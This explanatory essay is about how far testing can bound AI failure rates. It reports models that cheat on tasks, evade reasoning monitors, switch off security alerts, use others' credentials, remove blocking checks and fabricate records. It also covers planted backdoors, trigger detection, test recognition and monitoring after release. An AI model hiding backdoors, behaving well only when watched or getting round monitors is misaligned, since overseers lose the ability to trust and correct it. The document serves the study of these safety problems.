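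Without the secret key, nobody can find in a reasonable amount of time an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help, because each signature works for only one message. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

If one input in 2¹²⁸ contains a valid signature, the probability that a billion random tests include such an input is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The usual upper bound on p, three in a billion, would be correct, and the true p would be far lower, but the company could still make the model fail whenever it liked.

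Someone who reads the model's parameters might notice the signature check, even if they cannot trigger it. The second construction prevents this for certain simple networks, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company trains the network honestly on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. Nobody can efficiently distinguish them from ordinary random numbers unless certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are easier than cryptographers think. A similar construction for networks with a single layer of ReLU units relies instead on the assumption that a hidden pattern in noisy data is hard to find.

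In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the researchers, mentions a precedent for this form of tampering, Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to have a backdoor. The bank would therefore need proof that the random numbers were genuine and that the company followed the training procedure. A weakness of the second construction is that every trigger adds the same secret change to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after can copy the change.

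The result also means that no efficient checker can accept a reasonable share of the honest networks of this kind while rejecting every one with a backdoor. Such a checker would tell the two apart, which the proof rules out. An honest developer who wants a certificate would have to use another kind of network or another training method.

But the second construction does not cover language models, because training adjusts all of their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether its backdoor could survive further training. The signature backdoor can survive further training, but only its triggers, not its presence, are provably hidden from someone who can read the parameters. Neither result shows that any existing model has a backdoor, or that ordinary training would produce one by accident.

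The paper also describes a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The user runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. If the trigger is a much smaller change than the noise, it has little effect. This is guaranteed only for triggers that small, and more noise makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

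### Looking for triggers inside language models

Attackers can also plant a backdoor in a language model by adding examples to its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this method can't give the attacker the same protection as a secret key. The attacker starts with a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers and uses it to label the training examples. If the attack works, the trained model responds only to the triggers, so it has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a copy, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

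This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker changes the random numbers or the model itself, while Kaneko's can affect the model only through the labels. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which access to the parameters doesn't automatically provide. If the trigger is rare, the defender may have no examples until somebody uses it. The theorem is therefore more helpful for investigating an attack than for approving a model before release.

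Other researchers try to find triggers without such examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that compares a model's internal activations across groups of prompts. It ranked the trigger group far above harmless ones in all eight backdoored models tested. For a model with a trigger about obsession with Harry Potter, it also flagged related groups, such as obsession with other fictional series, so a tester may find the right area without guessing the exact trigger. Even if the eight models were a random sample of backdoored models, eight successes would show with 95% confidence only that the detector works on at least 69% of such models.

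Attackers are also likely to adapt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that can identify part of a trigger phrase from a model's parameters, without running the model. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew which parameters the method examines, the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight of those models that the abstract describes in detail.

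A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) includes a model that misbehaves when a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer. Methods that read activations worked less well on this trigger than on a fixed marker. An overview in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that triggers are still hard to detect when they vary or depend on general features of the text.

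### How often models recognise tests

Signs of a test can act as a trigger that nobody planted. Researchers call a model's ability to notice these signs test recognition or evaluation awareness. They mainly measure it by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, or by checking whether its activations differ between tests and real use.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The lowest test rate is 33.5 percentage points above the highest rate in real cases. Apart from sampling error, d is therefore at least about 0.33 for every model,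 so we can infer very little about use from the bound p + d.

Anthropic uses the second approach in its system cards. An investigator with access to the model's activations reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the activations link recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the rates from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

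| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, the Astra model also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In an earlier study of its own models, OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training meant to improve capabilities. A model can also mention grading and oversight less often as training continues, so a low rate doesn't show that it has stopped noticing tests.

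Other companies' models also have this ability. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on the activations of six openly available models. For every model, the best classifier scored a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70% of the time, so d must be at least 0.22 for those two sets of prompts.

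### What models do when they recognise a test

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study finding that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a study that treats recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it as separate abilities.

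The results of Hsu and Arnesen are harder to interpret. Their safety test checked whether models respect warnings they come across while working. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed what the test measured succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warnings for an attack. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description lowered the score. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

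In other experiments, models behaved better when they had reason to think someone was watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated on most of the other tasks built as traps, but it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task. The experiments took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

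Researchers in India tested ten mostly older models on everyday dilemmas, with a rule to follow and a hint about whether anyone might monitor the answers. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when the hint suggested monitoring, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

Test results can therefore be too good or too bad, and the size of the error varies between models and tests, so a tester can't correct for it with one standard adjustment. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's card reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but contains little about how this changes the model's behaviour.

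### When discounting recognised tests is enough

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass every test it recognises, just as a model that always behaves well would. Only tests that the model doesn't recognise can therefore help testers tell the two apart.

If the model recognises a share a of n clean tests, and the rest resemble real use, the bound on its failure probability when it doesn't suspect a test is about

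3/(n × (1 − a)).

The tester only has to know that the share of tests the model recognised was no higher than a, not which tests they were. The next table applies this to 10,000 clean tests.

| Share recognised | Tests that count | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 84% | 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

At 84%, about the highest rate in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the tester can still make up for the loss by running about six times as many tests. At 99%, it would take a hundred times as many. But these calculations need the true share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and the tester can see only those where its written reasoning mentions one. If the reasoning mentions a test in half of the runs and the model silently recognises another 49%, the bound is 3% instead of 0.06%.

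Discounting also fails if the model recognises the most important tests more often than others. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 tests give the model a chance to do serious harm, and it recognises 99% of those. The remaining five only show that the failure probability is below 45%, even if the model recognises very few of the other 9,500. This is a realistic concern because tests designed to tempt a model often look more artificial than ordinary work.

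*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

### Tests built from real traffic

Building tests from real conversations can make them harder to recognise. Prompts from actual users resemble the operating distribution more closely than prompts a tester invents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and audits.

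When an agent tries to read a file or search the web during a simulation, another program has to make up the result. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in these results can reveal the simulation to the model, even if the conversation is real. More capable models detect these inconsistencies more easily, so later models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not.

Past traffic also can't show how people will use new abilities. If 5% of next month's requests are of a kind users have never made before, d is at least 0.05. The logs may include some attacks on the old model, but attackers will look for different weaknesses in the new one.

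### Monitoring after release

Monitoring observes real use directly, so it does not depend on how closely a test resembles that use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a new model for long tasks had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. The company paused this use, built new tests from the incidents and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It found that improving the model's results on the new tests also made its behaviour safer in actual use.

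A gradual release can limit the harm from failures that testers missed. Suppose a developer first gives a model 1% of a billion daily uses. If a perfect monitor finds no failure among these 10 million uses, p is below 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. At full scale, that would still allow up to 300 failures a day, or 600 if the monitor catches only half of them. Gradual release is a sensible way to find frequent failures whose effects people can reverse, but it is much less suitable for a failure that would be a disaster the first time it happened.

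Finding no problems in the first stage also provides little evidence about triggers that haven't occurred yet. Hilton's imaginary model that changes its behaviour in 2032 would pass any amount of monitoring before then.

Monitoring can also fail. Infobae describes an agent at OpenAI that switched off security alerts because it thought a user's request not to send Slack messages covered them. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6.2 that the Astra model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. Fewer alerts could therefore mean either that the model has become safer or that the monitor is missing more.

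OpenAI also uses other AI agents to search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their work and fabricated records. Such findings prove that a failure is possible but set no upper limit on how often it happens, as with the lower bounds from searching for harmful answers.

### Changing what the model recognises

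Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its recognition of tests and see how its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Because they already knew how its behaviour differed between the two, they could check that the method worked.

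Anthropic has tried this on a Claude model without such a planted difference. According to a system card that Ivanov quotes, suppressing one of the model's internal representations of being in a test moderately increased misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Even with the suppression, it behaved better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without any.

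Suppressing other representations of tests had much smaller effects, as did random changes to the activations. The random changes served as a control, because any interference with a model might make it behave worse. If suppression changes the failure rate, the original result was unreliable. But an unchanged rate doesn't show that the result was reliable, because the model may recognise tests in a way that the researchers haven't found.
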